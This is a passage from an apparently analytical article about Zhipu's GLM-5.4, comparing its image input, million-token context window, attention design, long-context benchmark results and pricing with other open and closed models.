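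Zhipu's claim that GLM-5.4 equals models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters is harder to check. An obvious comparison is a 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8, but the leaderboard lists it without a current score. That version of Qwen3.8 has a 262,000-token window, so GLM-5.4 can take in about four times as much text.

Image input could by itself raise GLM-5.4's score slightly. HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, counts for 10% of the index. It includes 272 questions with an image, which are worth at most 2.7 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro answers 37% of the whole test correctly. At the same rate on the image questions, GLM-5.4 would gain about one point, so most of any large gain would have to come from something else.

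### Images and a million tokens in one model

Closed models have combined image input with a million-token context window for years. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted images, video and up to a million tokens in February 2024. Anthropic's Claude models have accepted images since March 2024. 雷峰网's testers gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same photograph as GLM-5.4, so it accepts images too.

Among open-weight models, Meta's combined image input with a million-token window well before Zhipu's. Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, which both accept images, in April 2025. The leaderboard lists a window of one million tokens for Maverick and ten million for Scout. Scout's window was still the largest in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* on 5 December 2026. Meta's licence is less permissive than the MIT licence. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission,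 much as the largest cloud providers need Z.ai's approval to sell access to GLM-5.3.

GLM-5.3-Flash joined them in August 2026. Artificial Analysis's current page on the model lists text and image input, a million-token window and open weights, as Z.ai does. Other models may also qualify, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision. The leaderboard lists a million-token window for both, and their names suggest image input, but the leaderboard has no column for release dates or licences.

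GLM-5.4 accepts images and has a million-token context window, as the closed flagships do, and its weights are downloadable, like those of Llama 4 and Flash. It has more than twice as many parameters as Flash and presumably gives better answers. That advantage may be modest, because the text-only GLM-5.3 is also more than twice Flash's size and leads it by only 4 points on the index.

The two Zhipu models reach a million tokens by different methods. Flash combines sparse attention with "KDA linear attention", according to gen-ai.news' *Z.ai Releases GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). KDA stands for Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot AI developed. A linear attention layer doesn't keep a separate key and value for every earlier token. It keeps one table of numbers with a fixed size and updates it as each token arrives:

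new table = faded old table + correction from the new token

The layer retrieves information about earlier tokens by multiplying the current token's query with this table. The table stays the same size, so each token takes no more work or memory after a million tokens than after a thousand, but details fade or overwrite one another. Flash's sparse attention layers can go back to individual tokens that the table has lost.

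GLM-5.4 very probably keeps the attention mechanism of the GLM-5 base model. If so, it has no such summary table, but stores an entry for every token and relies on the indexer to choose the right ones. Flash's results at 800,000 tokens, good or bad, would therefore be weak evidence about GLM-5.4. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are better guides to how it handles long text, though neither accepts images.

Nobody has yet published a score that ranks GLM-5.4's image understanding against these models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, the results page for its long-document test, also describes the company's other evaluations, two of which would suit this comparison. VIALS-AA consists of questions about the evidence in scientific images. In the Multimodal Knowledge Agent test, from Google DeepMind, an agent receives visually dense files, such as architectural drawings and engineering schematics, and must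 produce the work a professional would deliver. This is close to the work the hosts recommend GLM-5.4 for, and a better check than university exam questions.

Another of the company's tests, AA-3D, could settle the reviewers' disagreement about whether GLM-5.4 or OpenAI's models design better 3D scenes. Models turn a written brief into an interactive 3D scene, and people vote for one of two results without knowing which model made each. Because the brief is text, AA-3D would measure design and programming but not the vision encoder.

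### Long documents up to 100,000 tokens

Chinese models lead AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents. On 16 November the top three were Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 88.7%, StepFun's Step 5 Preview with 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 86.3%. The test has only 100 questions, so the differences between these scores are too small to mean much. Still, the ranking shows that the gap between open and closed models on the overall index doesn't appear on every kind of task.

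GLM-5.2 scored 71% in June, possibly on an earlier version of the test. If the versions are comparable, it trailed Kimi K3 by nearly 18 points, too large a gap to be chance. GLM-5.2 had the same million-token window as Kimi K3, but it was clearly weaker on documents of about 100,000 tokens.

You also can't tell much about a model's general ability from its AA-LCR score, or the reverse. Step 5 Preview scores 29 on the Intelligence Index, 3 points below GLM-5.3 and 17 below Kimi K3.1 Pro, yet it beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on AA-LCR. GLM-5.4 has no overall index score yet, and one wouldn't show how well the model reads a stack of reports.

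Scores near 90% suggest that the leading models have little room left to improve on AA-LCR. They have far more room on Artificial Analysis's medical test, *MLCR-AA*, which asks questions that require models to combine information from long, fragmented medical records, as people do when they review insurance claims. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a pass rate of 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 41.7% each.

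Claude Sonnet 5.5 also has the best completeness score, 64.8%, which is 23 points above its pass rate. You would expect a gap like that when an answer needs many separate facts. If a model finds each relevant fact 95% of the time and its misses are independent, it will find all the facts for a ten-fact question only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 90% per fact, the figure falls to 35%. An agent that has to update every call to a function in a large program has the same problem, because one missed call can break the program.

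No GLM model is in the top three of either test. MLCR-AA would be the more useful one for ranking GLM-5.4, because no model scores close to the maximum on it.

### Why the window is longer than the usable length

The advertised window is only the maximum input the software accepts, and studies from 2025 found that accuracy often falls long before that limit.

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2025) hides one fact in a long text and asks about it in different words. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. The model has to connect the opera house with Dresden, where it is located, while searching the text, because it can't answer by matching words.

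"NoLiMa: Long-Context Evaluation Beyond Literal Matching" tested 13 models with advertised windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. OpenAI's GPT-4o was among the best and still fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. The study defines a model's effective length as the longest input at which it keeps at least 85% of its short-text score. By that standard, Gemini 1.5 Pro had an effective length of 2,000 tokens, compared with an advertised window of two million.

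Poor search only partly explains why models do worse on long inputs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian, Ronanki and colleagues gave five models mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks inside increasingly long inputs. Performance fell by 14% to 85% as the input grew, even when a model could repeat the relevant passage perfectly. It also fell when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, and even when they blocked attention to the irrelevant tokens.

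That last experiment matters for GLM-5.4 because its indexer is meant to do something similar, letting each layer attend to only 2,048 selected tokens. If the result carries over to newer models, even an indexer that always selected the right tokens wouldn't make a long input as easy to handle as a short one. Position may be part of the reason, since the model has to relate tokens much farther apart than most of those it was trained on.

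Selection should still help with another cause of lost accuracy, which follows from the attention formula. Suppose the relevant token's score is 5 points higher than every other token's. Softmax gives it a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + N − 1), where N is the number of tokens in the comparison and e⁵ is about 148:

| Tokens compared | Weight of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.9% |
| 2,048 | 6.8% |
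| 100,000 | 0.15% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015% |

With ordinary attention, the same advantage in score gives the relevant token almost no weight at a million tokens, because the many irrelevant tokens together outweigh it. With sparse attention, its weight stays at 6.8% however long the input gets, provided the indexer selects it. Real models learn much sharper scores than this, so ordinary attention does better than the table suggests. Still, this dilution explains why sparse attention can occasionally beat ordinary attention on long text, as it did on one of the two hidden-item tests in Zhipu's own comparison.

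Developers' own results at a full million tokens differ greatly. Several developers use MRCR, a test built from a very long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about a particular animal. The model must then reproduce one of the answers, such as the sixth poem. All the poems look relevant, so the model has to keep track of their order.

In the version with eight identical requests, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro averaged 77.0% on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and 26.3% at one million. It kept about a third of its score, well below the 85% that *NoLiMa* requires, so its usable length for this task was far shorter than its window. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens, about four times the 18.5% scored by the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also had a million-token window.

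These models are old by December 2026 standards, and the current ones are probably much better. Claude Opus 4.6 shows how fast the usable length can grow while the advertised length stays the same. But these models' results vary so widely that GLM-5.4 could be anywhere from excellent to nearly useless at this task with the same specifications.

Training length accounts for some of the gap between the size of a model's window and its results. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on sequences of 256,000 tokens and relied on generalization to reach ten million, about 40 times as long. Z.ai seems to have been more careful. It spent several months training GLM-5.2 for long programming jobs before advertising a million-token window, but it hasn't said how much of that training used inputs near the limit.

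### The price of a token and the price of a task

GLM-5.4 costs the same per token as every Zhipu flagship since GLM-5.1. When Artificial Analysis tested GLM-5.2 in June, Z.ai charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Over the same period, the context window has become five times as long, and GLM-5.4 adds image input.

That price is high for an open-weight model. Artificial Analysis puts the median price for open-weight models above 150 billion parameters at $0.53 for input and $2.10 for output. GLM-5.3-Flash accepts the same kinds and amount of input and costs $0.15 and $0.50 at Z.ai, so GLM-5.4 costs about nine times as much per token.

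*GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* lists only one standard rate, so very long prompts appear to cost no more per token than short ones. Google, by contrast, charged $2 per million input tokens for its closed model Gemini 3 Pro when the prompt had up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 when it was longer. A full million-token prompt therefore cost about $4, nearly three times as much as with GLM-5.4.

The cost of finished work looks quite different. In June, DeepLearning.AI wrote that GLM-5.2 could give developers abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost. By autumn, OpenAI had reversed that advantage. Its closed model GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on the new index at $1.27 per task, about a quarter of the cost of GLM-5.3, which scored 32 at $5.01. GPT-6.2 Astra, which is stronger than Sol, also costs a dollar less per task than GLM-5.3. Claude Fable 5.2 is the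 only model in the table that costs more than GLM-5.3.

Agents process far more tokens than they generate, which helps explain how a model with moderate token prices can become expensive. To complete the index, GLM-5.3-Flash processed 9.74 billion input tokens and generated 124 million output tokens, a ratio of about 79 to 1. Most of the input is the same conversation, resent with every request. If GLM-5.4 used the same numbers of tokens and 95% of the input came from Z.ai's cache, the run would cost about $3,630, with output accounting for only 15%. At Mistral's lower price for cached input, the total would be about $2,520.

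GLM-5.4 could turn out more expensive per task than GLM-5.3, because the reviewers found that it thinks for so long. A lower effort setting would reduce the expense but can also reduce quality. At low effort, GLM-5.3 used 63 million tokens on the index instead of 135 million and took 15 minutes per task instead of 26.5, but its score fell from 32 to 23. For difficult agent tasks, the savings may not justify the lower quality.

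Price per task is therefore a weak reason to choose GLM-5.4 over a closed model, unless it uses far fewer tokens than its predecessor. The published weights are a stronger reason, because a hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines and keep its documents and screenshots there, which it can't do with Claude, GPT or Gemini. It can also run Flash this way at a much lower price, so GLM-5.4 is worth choosing over Flash only if it does the work better, which independent tests haven't yet measured.
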